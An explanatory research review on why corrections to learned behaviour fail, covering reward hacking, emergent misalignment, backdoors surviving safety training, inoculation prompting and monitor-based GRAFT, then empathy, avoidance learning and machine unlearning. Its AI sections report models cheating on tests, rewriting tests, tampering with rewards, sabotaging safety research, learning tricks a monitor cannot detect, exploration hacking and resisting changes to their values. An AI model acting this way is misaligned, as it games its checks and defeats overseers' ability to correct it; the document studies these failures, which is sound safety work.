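### Safety training that holds in chat but not in agentic tasks

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that after their models learned to cheat on programming tasks, they also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this kind of spread from narrow training emergent misalignment. The team then gave the models safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat.

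According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task through a series of actions. These models would have passed an evaluation limited to conversation. MacDiarmid and colleagues found three measures that worked better: preventing the hacking in the first place, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable.

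This looks like ABA renewal, since the models learned the bad behaviour in programming tasks, were corrected in chat and were then tested in tasks like the original ones. But in renewal experiments the rat hears the same tone in both rooms, so it has direct evidence that the tone no longer brings a shock. Chat training gave the models little or no evidence about agentic tasks, so the correction may never have generalized to them.

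Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues is closer to renewal because the questions stayed the same. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it misaligned in general, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. On the standard questions, misaligned answers almost disappeared. When the prompt also told the model to format its answer as Python code, the rate of misaligned answers was ten times higher.

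Even so, that higher rate was only 0.41%, or about one answer in 240. The coding format probably mattered before the correction too, since in earlier work with GPT-4o, reminders of coding raised misaligned answers from 20% to 65% without any correction. Some of the remaining difference may therefore reflect stronger original learning in the coding format, as it may in rats that return to the room where they were first shocked.

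The context had a much larger effect when insecure code and good conversation were mixed in a single round of training. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22% of the time in the coding format and almost never outside it. Here the model could learn from the start which behaviour went with which kind of prompt, because it had no earlier behaviour to unlearn.

An agent's record of its past actions can also act as a context. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten word games in a row while remembering the earlier ones, with the answer hidden in a file they could open. Once a model had opened the file in one game, it almost always did so again. Its weights had not changed, so a cheat can persist within a session without further training. Some of this may be a selection effect, because the model may already have been more likely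 to cheat in the runs where it cheated once.

### How long a correction lasts

Two studies from 2024 found bad behaviour that outlasted attempts to train it away. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a series of tasks with increasingly serious ways to game the reward, ending with the chance to tamper with the reward itself. Retraining the models not to game the easier tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The behaviour survived training on further examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that cause the bad behaviour and penalise it. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse, but the British government's AI Security Institute lists the replication of that result as an open question.

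Later work suggests that persistence depends heavily on how trainers make the correction. In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow wrong hints in multiple-choice questions. Hints changed a correct answer to the suggested wrong one on 26% of questions before this training and 70% after it. They also trained a second version on insecure code, which made it misaligned.

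The study compared three corrections: training on examples of good answers, ordinary reinforcement learning, and a form of reinforcement learning called PEARL. PEARL also starts some attempts partway through a bad answer and rewards the model for recovering, which gives it practice in situations that a mostly corrected model would rarely reach by itself. In the version trained on insecure code, both kinds of reinforcement learning followed a short round of training on good examples.

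| Correction | Followed wrong hints | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | Misaligned answers | After 6,000 more examples of insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good examples | 6.0% | 11.5% | 3.6% | 17.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.3% | 12.7% | 0.75% | Under 1% |
| PEARL | 1.7% | 3.8% | 0% | About 0% |

Training on the unrelated reasoning examples roughly doubled hint-following in every corrected model, even though the examples contained no wrong hints. As in spontaneous recovery, the behaviour returned without being retrained. But none of the corrected models reached the original model's rate of 26%, so the examples may only have moved them back towards their normal behaviour.

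These corrections also did more than undo the bad training. Undoing it should have returned the model to its original rate of being misled by 26% of the hints, but after PEARL it was misled by 1.7%, so it had learned to resist hints that the original model often followed. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, training on good examples held up better than PEARL against heavy retraining on wrong hints.

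Trainers can also correct the data before a model learns from it. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on 605 examples of reward hacking mixed with harmless ones, which raised its hacking score from 20.9 to 63.5 out of 100. Deleting 151 of the bad examples made no difference. Replacing them with honest answers to the same prompts lowered the score by 21 points, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.2). A drop would be expected, because only the replacements gave the model a different answer to learn for the same prompts.

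### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting leaves the flawed reward or data in place but changes what the model learns from it. Trainers add an instruction that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when training ends. In a simple example from *Inoculation Prompting*, every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the prompt says "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English afterwards. Because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, training does less to make Spanish a general habit.

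MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, although the models still learned to hack. They suggest that models learn to associate cheating with broader wrongdoing from their initial training text, and that permission to cheat interrupts this association. Jose and Stastny found a similar benefit in their own training runs, where inoculated models hacked but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. The invented documents, which also presented hacking as acceptable, had the opposite effect. Models trained on them described hacking as acceptable when asked but became more misaligned after learning to hack, so their stated beliefs were a poor guide to how they would generalise.

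*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models, a larger drop than placebo prompts produced. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found no measurable benefit from the method in open models. They acknowledge that those models were rarely misaligned to begin with and that the margins of error were wide, so this is weak evidence against the method.

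A more serious concern is that the instruction may become a trigger for the behaviour. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that a model can tie a behaviour to even an arbitrary fixed prompt, so that removing the prompt hides the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues saw this when they trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model later identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers to prompts in the training format. With inoculation, it almost never did so unless the researchers restored the instruction, which brought the persona back nearly every time. Some instructions with the opposite meaning also brought it back.

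The risk seems smaller in conditions closer to reinforcement learning. When GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong trivia answers it had written itself, restoring the instruction made 11.6% of its answers to other questions misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. But at best, inoculation stops a behaviour from becoming general, and it does not remove a behaviour the model has already learned.

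### Routing unwanted learning into removable parts

Another approach is to penalise cheating whenever a monitor detects it. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, penalties brought hacking below 20% while the model's honest performance kept improving. Inoculation also reduced hacking but hurt performance more. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best, keeping hacking near zero while the model solved about 78% of puzzles. All these remedies needed a way to tell which attempts were cheats.

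In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same puzzles with a monitor that could detect only the most common trick. Penalties eliminated that trick, but the model then learned another and used it in about 26% of attempts. The monitor could not detect the new trick, so a trainer who relied on it would have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

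Their alternative, GRAFT, uses the monitor to choose which weights training changes, rather than to adjust the reward. They add two sets of new weights, called adapters, to a model whose original weights stay fixed. When the monitor flags an attempt, training changes only the "forget" adapter. Other attempts change both adapters. The model also practises separate programming problems that offer no exploits, using only the "retain" adapter. At the end, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

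Since the monitor never lowers a reward, the model gains nothing by avoiding detection. Before the researchers deleted one of the model's two adapters, Qwen3-8B used the detectable trick in up to 38% of attempts, and the hidden tricks did not spread, probably because the detectable one already earned reward. After the deletion, hacking of every kind was close to zero, and the model solved 16 percentage points more puzzles than at the start. Deleting an adapter was not enough by itself, since the model still hacked 22% of the time when the researchers let every attempt change both adapters before deleting one.

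GRAFT can fail if every attempt becomes a hack, because the model then has no honest attempts to learn from. Useful skills may also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed, and in the six simpler tasks GRAFT often led to worse performance on the intended task than penalties did. Hacking can persist if what the forget adapter learns from detected cheats does not extend to undetected ones. The monitors in these experiments had simple, fixed blind spots, which may not resemble a real monitor's errors.

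Deleting weights removes anything that only those weights held, so GRAFT comes closer to erasure than a correction that trains the same weights again. But undetected hacks can also change the adapter that remains, which may keep some of what they taught even if the model rarely hacks. In a larger test, versions of Qwen3-32B were told outright to find ways to cheat on 99 programming tasks. The version trained with GRAFT never cheated, while the untrained model and one trained only on honest examples each cheated on about 30% of the tasks. These results come from a single training run for each method. If they hold up, GRAFT made the model resist an instruction to cheat that it would otherwise sometimes have followed, rather than returning it to the state it would have been in without the bad examples.

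## Whether a learner should keep updating what it values

To remove an exploit, trainers rely on the learner to keep revising what it values, but the same process could remove something worth keeping. For example, if a person's sympathy for others began as a mistaken expectation of reward, ordinary experience ought to correct it. Beren Millidge and Steven Byrnes, who both write about the brain and AI, have debated since 2023 whether it would. Byrnes later extended the argument to whether an AI system should ever stop updating its desires.

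### Whether empathy could survive as a mistake

Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that empathy arises from how brains learn to predict reward, so evolution did not need to build it specially. A brain cannot experience the reward for every possible situation, so it has to learn a predictor that estimates reward from its internal model of the world. That model probably represents eating or being in pain similarly for oneself and for others, because separate concepts would take about twice as much storage and data to learn. If the predictor gives similar values to similar representations, it will assign some value to another person's pleasure, even if reward only ever came from one's own.

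In a comment on the essay, Byrnes objected that this value should not last. Suppose a learner is rewarded only when it eats chocolate. Seeing someone else eat chocolate might at first make it expect a reward, but none follows, so the prediction error is negative and the expectation falls.

*Against empathy-by-default* (Byrnes, 2024) also disputes the earlier steps. A useful model of the world has to distinguish "I am eating tofu" from "Ahmed is eating tofu", since only one of them relieves my hunger. Once the model separates two situations, the predictor can learn a different value for each. Adults who like tofu do not like feta just because it looks similar. Byrnes accepts that a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly be pleased to see someone else hugged, but he expects experience to eliminate the pleasure almost at once.

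A calculation with the Rescorla-Wagner rule supports him on the behaviour but not on erasure. In this calculation, the expectation is the sum of three strengths, one for chocolate being eaten, one for "it is me" and one for "it is someone else". After the learner has eaten many chocolates, the first two strengths are 0.5 each. Watching someone else eat a chocolate then produces an expectation of 0.5, half of what the learner's own chocolate produces. If the learner's own chocolates now alternate with other people's, at a learning rate of 0.2, the expectation for other people's falls to about 0.02 after ten of each.

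However, the strength for chocolate itself settles at ⅓ rather than zero, and the strength for "it is someone else" settles at −⅓, so the two cancel. The empathic response disappears through inhibition, and a third of the original pleasure would return whenever the person lost track of whose experience it was.

Millidge cites a brain-imaging study of Israeli-Jewish and Palestinian adolescents that looks like suppression of this kind. Both groups first responded empathically to people on either side, then their response to the other side was inhibited while their response to their own side grew. This suggests that people can learn to inhibit an empathic response, but it does not show where the response came from. His other evidence does not show this either. Rats become more sensitive to pain after seeing another rat shocked, and people empathise more with those who resemble them, but an evolved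 mechanism could produce both effects.

Byrnes took empathy's persistence in adults as a sign that something protects it. Millidge replied that empathy often fades, since people become desensitised to what they see repeatedly. Byrnes thought people might instead learn to turn their attention away from unpleasant sights. Millidge answered that pleasant empathy fades too, although people would have a reason to seek it out. He also agreed with other commenters that strong optimisation would probably eliminate the effect, so he and Byrnes disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest.

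### What might protect sympathy

Millidge suggests that the brain may pass the prediction error to another region, which checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then supplies a real reward or punishment. A friend's pleasure would then be rewarding in itself, so the expectation would be correct. Byrnes asks how such a region could tell friends from enemies, and what it would do with the information.

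Byrnes's own proposal, in *Social drives 1* (2025), relies on generalisation that happens before the reward signal instead of after it. His example is a fear of spiders. Evolution can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that is nearby and out of sight. If only the learned expectation of punishment generalised from seen to unseen spiders, someone who saw a spider and closed their eyes would feel better, because no punishment would arrive while their eyes were shut. They would soon learn that unseen spiders are harmless. But if the thought of a nearby spider can trigger the inborn punishment signal, the expectation is confirmed each time and persists.

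Sympathy could work the same way. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes proposes that inborn detectors for faces, voices and other human features train a predictor that recognises when one is thinking about another person. The predictor learns only when the detectors confirm that someone is present, but it still triggers sympathy at other times. The thought of a distant friend in pain is therefore unpleasant, and the friend's absence does not train the predictor to stop responding. This is a hypothesis about circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that researchers have not yet confirmed.

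Preventing a learner from updating its values would also preserve mistakes, such as people's sympathy for teddy bears. Sympathy with suffering is unpleasant, so it also gives people a reason to look away, or to start seeing the sufferer as an enemy or as less than a person. A response that no experience can correct may persist because it makes the learner avoid whatever triggers it.

People may not need special circuits to stay kind if kindness keeps being rewarded. One commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* argued that children depend on others, learn that other people's welfare predicts their own, and later find that being nice is still rewarded in almost every setting. Byrnes doubts that the effects of childhood incentives would last. He was not allowed to drive as a child, and started without a second thought when he was old enough. His example counts against the idea that childhood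 lessons persist without reward, but it doesn't address the commenter's claim that kindness is still rewarded in adulthood.

Researchers could test this directly with artificial agents. They could reward an agent only for its own food, place it among similar agents, and track how much value it assigns to their meals. The others' welfare would have to have no effect on the agent's own reward. If the value rose briefly and fell to zero, Byrnes would be right that empathy needs protection. If it remained after thousands of meals that the agent had watched but not shared, Millidge's original argument would be much stronger. Researchers could test Byrnes's own mechanism by silencing the proposed circuit in an animal and checking whether this ends its concern for others without affecting its other desires.

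### Fears that are never tested

Prediction error can correct an association only if the learner finds out what happens. In an experiment published in 1953, Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne taught dogs to avoid a shock by jumping over a barrier when a buzzer sounded. Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) recount in *Avoidance learning* that the dogs kept jumping long after the researchers had switched off the shock for good.

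Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory, the leading theory at the time, held that the buzzer comes to cause fear through ordinary conditioning, and that the relief of escaping the buzzer then reinforces the jump. Krypotos and colleagues count the dogs' continued jumping as evidence against the theory, because repeated buzzers without shock should have extinguished the fear and with it the reason to jump. But a dog that jumps in time has the same experience whether the shock is on or off: it hears the buzzer, jumps and feels no shock. If it expects jumping to prevent the shock, it gets no prediction error.

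A dog that jumps away in 99 of every 100 trials tests its expectation only ten times in 1,000 trials. If each test removes a fifth of its fear, those 1,000 trials reduce its fear only as much as ten trials would in a dog that cannot jump. Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018), in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*, conclude that avoidance can greatly slow the loss of a false belief but cannot strengthen the belief.

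Lack of evidence does not always fully explain why avoidance persists. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* describes a strain of anxious rats, called WKY, that avoided less by the end of a session without shocks, so they had evidently learned something. Yet they avoided again on the first trial of the next session. Housing them in pairs sped up the decline within a session but did not prevent the return. This looks more like spontaneous recovery than an untested belief.

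Blocking the avoidance response forces a learner to test whether the danger is still there. In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, people learned to press a button that prevented an unpleasant outcome. The researchers then removed the button or told participants that it was unavailable. Fear of the danger signal returned sharply and then gradually extinguished. When the button became available again, participants pressed it again.

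This might mean the fear had survived extinction, but pressing the button took almost no effort, so even a small remaining doubt would justify it. When the researchers later said the button was unavailable again, the expectation of danger rose again in people who had received a short extinction phase, but not in those who had received a long one. The additional evidence of safety had apparently made the fear less likely to return.

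Long practice at avoidance may make it harder to undo. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats learned to step onto a platform to avoid shocks that followed a tone. Then, for four days, the tone played without shocks while a barrier blocked the platform. At the end, rats with 20 days of training still froze more than rats with eight. Yet *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* reports that rats with two days of avoidance training extinguished normally afterward. The amount of practice could explain the difference, though the 20-day rats had also spent longer hearing the tone as a warning.

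Punishing an avoidance response can make it harder to unlearn. *Punishment* (Solomon, 1964) describes how the response at first grows stronger if the experimenter punishes it with the same shock that established it. In an experiment by James Carlsmith, some rats learned to run from a shock and others from a loud horn. Rats in both groups stopped running sooner when they were punished with the other group's stimulus. One plausible reason is that a rat that runs because it fears a shock takes another shock as confirmation of the danger.

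### Trapped priors

Some fears persist even in people who encounter what they fear. In 2021 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander called the belief behind such a fear a trapped prior. A prior is what someone expects before the evidence arrives, and the brain combines the two to produce an experience. For someone terrified of dogs, an hour in a room with a calm Rottweiler may be so frightening that it seems to confirm the fear.

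The idea can be written as

experience = w × existing fear + (1 − w) × evidence

where w is the weight of the prior. With a harmless dog, the evidence is 0. If the person then moves their fear a fifth of the way towards the experience, a w of 0 removes 20% of the fear at each meeting and halves it after about three. A w of 0.9 removes only 2%, and halving the fear takes about 34 meetings. At a w of 1 the fear never changes.

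Mixing the two in this way cannot make the fear grow. The fear grows only if the encounter is worse than the person expected, perhaps because the panic is itself distressing. If w is 0.9 and panic adds 15% of the existing fear, the experience is 1.05 times as bad as expected, and the fear grows by 1% each time.

An ideal Bayesian reasoner would not make this mistake, because it would not count its own expectation as new evidence, so Alexander's account requires the brain to make an error of this kind. Studies cited by Krypotos and colleagues also provide evidence against the strongest version of his claim. Patients in these studies improved about equally whether they ended a session of exposure therapy while their fear was high or after it had fallen. If leaving in terror usually strengthened a fear, the patients who left early should have done worse.

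Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, explains trapped priors with the mechanism he proposes for sympathy. A predictor that can trigger the reaction it predicts will sometimes make its own prediction come true. If the idea of a spider causes physical arousal, and nothing in the brain separately signals that garden spiders are harmless, the prediction of arousal is correct, which corresponds to w = 1 in the formula. The mechanism that protects compassion from being unlearned could therefore also preserve a phobia.

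### The risks of updating and of stopping

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Byrnes imagines an AGI built like his picture of the brain, in which one algorithm learns how the world works and another adjusts the system's desires, in the form of a value function, to match its reward. For example, learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only a person's picture of the world, while trying a new activity and enjoying it also gives them a new desire.

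If a learner keeps updating what it values, its desires fit the reward function ever more closely, including its flaws. If human approval is part of the reward, a sufficiently capable system could obtain it by threatening people. On this view, reward hacking results from the learning algorithm working well. This is consistent with Højmark and colleagues' tests of OpenAI's o3, in which the later version of the model followed its grader's supposed preferences much more closely than the earlier one.

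Byrnes considers stopping updates to a system's desires while letting it keep learning about the world. This would limit how closely its desires fit the flaws, but it creates two other problems. In Byrnes's view, the minor problem is that the remaining desires depend on the order in which the system happened to learn things, which makes them hard to predict. The major one is that they refer to concepts, such as human flourishing, whose meaning may shift as the system learns more.

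He may underestimate how much early learning matters even in a system that keeps updating. In the comments he writes that a mouse will generally unlearn a signal quickly once it stops predicting food, so its behaviour depends mostly on its reward function and current environment. Extinction experiments support only part of this, because much of the association usually survives. Two animals with the same reward function and current environment can therefore behave differently after a change if one has an old association that can return.

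Another commenter pointed out that a system can update too much and too little at the same time, so a point between the two is not necessarily safe. For example, it might learn to exploit its reward on tasks it practises often, while its desires about rarer situations remain an accident of early training.

### Three ways to limit updates

The most direct method is for developers to find a concept such as human flourishing inside the system and edit the value function so that the system strongly desires it. They would then stop further updates, or at least prevent this desire from fading and any other from becoming as strong. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a version of this in 2022 and Byrnes another in 2023, though Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about it.

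A system could also limit its own updates. Byrnes has never smoked because he does not want to become addicted. Unlike the dogs, which kept jumping and so unintentionally missed the chance to learn, he avoids the experience because he foresees what it would do to him. An AI that understood its own training could likewise avoid situations where reward would change its desires. Ryan Greenblatt calls a similar behavior exploration hacking. Policy gradient training would be vulnerable to this because it gets no signal from actions the model never tries. A system with access to its own code could also lower its learning rate directly.

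Whether a learner should resist changes to its values depends on what it already wants, since resistance could protect good desires from a flawed reward or bad ones from correction. Byrnes expects systems with long-term goals to resist such changes by default, because losing a goal makes it less likely to be achieved. For example, a man leading a long campaign to prevent nuclear war would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. But people also welcome some changes in their values as they get older, so this resistance is not inevitable. One commenter replied that people may not pursue their goals hard enough to protect them, and that a far more capable system might.

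The same commenter argued that a desire doesn't always come with a motive to protect it. Someone whose quickest way to work goes through a foul-smelling passage can put on a mask, and their dislike of the smell gives them no reason not to. If an AI's honesty is only an immediate aversion of this sort, the AI may find a way to keep the aversion from being triggered while it pursues its longer-term goals. The aversion could then lose its influence even if training had fixed it in place.

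The third method is a reward that depends partly on what the system is thinking. Byrnes illustrates it with an all-powerful being who offers him a button. On the first day, he would press it, because doing so would save 100,000 people from HIV and only put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien he will never meet. The offers get worse each day, until pressing the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse that offer, even though nobody would know if he accepted.

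An AI in training might also start with small, undetected rule violations. If its reward depends only on visible behaviour and outcomes, each success teaches it that breaking rules unnoticed is worthwhile. Byrnes thinks he would respond differently because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant, and because his sense of what counts as suffering does not change while the victims are absent. A reward that responds to thoughts is not enough by itself, though, because curiosity is also such a reward and Byrnes believes it makes misalignment worse.

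One commenter estimated that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button, and attributed much good behaviour to the risk of being caught and to dependence on other people. Byrnes agreed, but his argument requires only that some people would refuse, because he uses them as evidence that such a motivation is possible.

### Why early stopping may not be enough

The simplest way to limit updates is early stopping, which here means setting the learning rate for desires to zero after a fixed time. Early stopping helps in ordinary machine learning because a network tends to learn the real pattern in its data before the noise. Byrnes doubts that desires develop in that order.

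Suppose each training step closes 10% of one desire's remaining gap to full strength and 1% of another's. After 20 steps they have reached 88% and 18% of full strength, and after 200 steps nearly 100% and 87%. If the faster-growing desire is the intended one, stopping at 20 steps gives a mostly good result. If it is the flaw, no stopping time helps, because the flaw is stronger at every point.

Wentworth is more hopeful in *Alignment by Default* (2020). He describes a system that could fit its training data with either a model of human values or a more complicated model of how people collected the data. If the intended goal is simpler, adding noise or otherwise favouring simple solutions could lead the system to learn it. Byrnes replies that "don't be misleading", for example, is not obviously simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", since both require a model of what the other person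 believes. He expects the system to learn "don't get caught" first, because people visibly react when they catch someone misleading them.

Experiments on language models support stopping updates in some cases and continuing them in others. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score rose before it fell, and in Beigi and colleagues' programming experiment, honest performance peaked before hacking took over. Stopping at the peak would have worked in both. But Wu and Tang's models often rewrote their tests before they turned to solving the problems. All these models had learned a great deal from human text before the reward was introduced, so the results may not apply to a system that acquires its desires from reward alone.

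Even where early stopping works, the trainer has to know when to stop. In the programming experiment, the peak appeared only on the complete tests, which were not part of the reward. A trainer who had those tests could have used them as the reward instead.

Researchers could test the disagreement directly by giving a system a flawed reward, saving copies throughout training, and presenting each copy with cases where the intended goal and the flaw lead to different choices. If Wentworth is right, early copies will follow the intended goal, and more noise in training will prolong this stage. If Byrnes is right, then for goals like honesty, even the earliest copies with a clear preference will follow the flaw.

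The methods that Byrnes takes more seriously block only particular updates, or block updates only in particular circumstances. To use them, developers have to know which changes would be harmful, and they cannot learn this from a fixed stopping time.

### How frozen values extend to new cases

Even if updates stop at the right moment, the system still has to apply its desires to situations it has never met. A concept like helpfulness combines associations that usually occur together but can conflict in a new situation. In Byrnes's example, persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith fits some meanings of "helpful" and conflicts with others. A person would think about the case and see how each outcome felt. A system with frozen desires might instead form a preference almost at random, or find every option slightly bad and do nothing.

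Byrnes suspects that people underestimate this problem because "human flourishing" partly means "good". When people ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they consult their own moral feelings, so the concept seems easy to apply to unfamiliar cases. An AI that had learned the concept without those feelings could make mistakes that people would find blatant. He admits that this is partly a hunch.

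Millidge replied that language models already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from human writing and later training. He also thinks much of morality comes from culture rather than inborn social feelings. People lived beside slaves for thousands of years, saw their suffering and mostly accepted it. Opposition spread through argument and example, and many people now feel it as strongly as any instinct. If people can turn ideas from their culture into feelings, an AI might be able to as well, without inborn compassion.

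In reply, Byrnes said that he might have been thinking about the problem of extending concepts wrongly. He also defended a role for inborn drives, arguing that people absorb culture because they want to be like those they admire, and that every moral movement appeals to some existing feeling such as compassion or indignation. No movement campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves, because that cause appeals to no such feeling. He thinks today's language models are mostly fine because they imitate people, but he expects reinforcement learning to weaken the influence of that imitation over time.

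Byrnes also points to studies in which identical twins raised by different families have similar personalities, which suggests that parents do little to shape adult values. But these twins usually grow up in the same country, so the studies provide little evidence about the influence of a whole culture. Byrnes accepts this limit and says a twin of Nelson Mandela raised among the Yanomami people of the Amazon would probably have had quite different goals.

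A useful experiment would be to train several copies of a language model with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks unrelated to morality, then ask each copy about moral dilemmas that arose after its training data ended. The results would support Millidge's view if the copies kept reaching conclusions that people accepted after careful thought. They would support Byrnes's view if the judgements became steadily stranger with more reinforcement learning, especially if the copies could still predict what people would say but no longer acted on those predictions.

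## Removing the influence of particular training data

Extinction, fine-tuning and a corrected reward all change a learner by giving it more experience. A patient who asks a hospital to delete her records instead wants its model to be as it would have been if it had not been trained on them. Cao and Yang (2015) named this problem "machine unlearning" in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. Deleting a record from a database leaves behind everything a system has computed from it, including any trained model. They called this derived data the record's lineage, and judged a solution by how completely and how quickly it removed the lineage.

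Besides privacy, they were concerned that a company may need to remove incorrect records, or false examples that an attacker planted in a malware detector's training data. One member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". The owner kept getting news about the show on his phone, even after he deleted the search from his history.

Privacy law made the problem more pressing. By October 2014, Google had removed 171,183 links under a "right to be forgotten" ruling by the European Union's highest court. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) write in *Machine Unlearning* that privacy laws in the EU, California and Canada include such a right. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to take reasonable steps to erase a person's data on request. Removing a link from a search index is much simpler than changing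 a model, but computer scientists tend to assume that the duty covers both. In *The Unseen Threat*, for instance, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) read the GDPR as requiring removal from trained models as well as databases.

A simple learner can forget a training example by subtracting its contribution from stored totals. Suppose a malware detector has seen 1,000 malicious programs, 300 of which contain a certain instruction, and it stores only those two totals. To forget one program that contains the instruction, it subtracts 1 from each total. The new totals, 999 and 299, are exactly what it would have stored if it had never seen that program. Cao and Yang used this approach on a version of Zozzle, a real malware detector. Forgetting took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day.

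Neural networks don't keep such totals. Each training step starts from weights that all earlier examples helped set, so the effect of every later example depends partly on the deleted one.

### Exact unlearning

Bourtoule and colleagues call unlearning exact if training a model on a dataset that includes a user's data, then deleting that data from the model, yields the same probability distribution over possible models as training on the same dataset without the user's data.

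The definition compares probabilities because training is random. A network starts from random weights and is trained on examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data give different networks. Two runs on different data can also give the same network. Inspecting a finished model therefore cannot establish that the deletion was exact, and the evidence has to come from the procedure that produced the model.

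Retraining from scratch without the data meets the definition but is expensive. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the cost with a method called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. Divide the training data into separate parts, called shards.
2. Train one model on each shard, and let no information pass between the models.
3. Within each shard, add the data in slices, and save the model's weights before each new slice.
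4. To make a prediction, let the models vote.

When a deletion request arrives, the company finds the shard and slice that contain the example. It restores that shard's model to the weights it had before training on that slice, then retrains it from there without the example. The other models weren't trained on the example, so they stay the same.

With 100,000 examples in 20 shards, one deletion requires retraining on at most 5,000 examples. This advantage shrinks quickly if the company handles requests in batches, because random deletions soon affect most of the shards. On average, K deletions affect 20 × (1 − 0.95ᴷ) shards.

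| Deletions handled together | Shards affected, on average | Examples to retrain on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 8 | 40,000 |
| 50 | 18 | 92,000 |
| 100 | 20 | 99,000 |

Handling 50 requests one at a time would require retraining on about 250,000 examples in total. That is a twentieth of the number needed for 50 full retrainings, but two and a half times the number needed for a single full retraining at the end. Slicing helps less than sharding. For a single request, it saves at most a third of the shard's retraining on average, because deleting data from an early slice means repeating nearly all of the shard's training.

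Using more shards reduces the computation needed for deletion but gives each model less data to learn from. In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers, and it lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories of pictures, it was only 1.36 times as fast and lost 19 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on public data reduced the loss considerably. Sharding also has to be in place from the start of training. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) notes that sharding is impractical for a large language model already trained and deployed.

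### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relax the definition so that the two procedures only have to be hard to tell apart. For every dataset, every deleted example and every test that someone might run on the resulting model,

P(positive result after deletion) ≤ e^ε × P(positive result after retraining) + δ

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. The number ε limits the ratio between the probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for cases that break the limit. If ε is 1 and δ is 0.0001, a test that is positive for 5% of retrained models can be positive for at most 13.6% of models after deletion. Setting both numbers to zero gives exact unlearning.

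Even if a deletion brings the weights close to those of a retrained model, the remaining difference can reveal that the deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each training example affects a different weight, and a weight is zero if its example was absent. If a deletion shrinks a weight to 0.001, the predictions nearly match those of a retrained model, but anyone who sees the nonzero weight knows that its example was used.

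Their method first estimates where retraining would have led:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w* is the list of weights that minimises the loss on all the data, and w⁻ is the list after deletion. Δ is the gradient, at w*, of the deleted example's share of the loss. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, at w*, of the loss on the remaining data, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula works because the gradients of all the examples sum to zero at the minimum. Without the deleted example, the remaining gradients sum to −Δ, so w* is no longer the minimum. Dividing this sum by the curvature gives the distance to the new minimum, which is the step Newton's method takes.

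Suppose a model has a single weight and minimises the sum of its squared distances from 2, 4 and 9. The best weight is their mean, 5. To delete the 9, we divide its gradient, 2 × (5 − 9) = −8, by the curvature from the other two numbers, 2 + 2 = 4, and add the result to the weight. The new weight is 5 + (−8)/4 = 3, which is the mean of 2 and 4. The step is exact here because the curvature of a squared error is the same everywhere.

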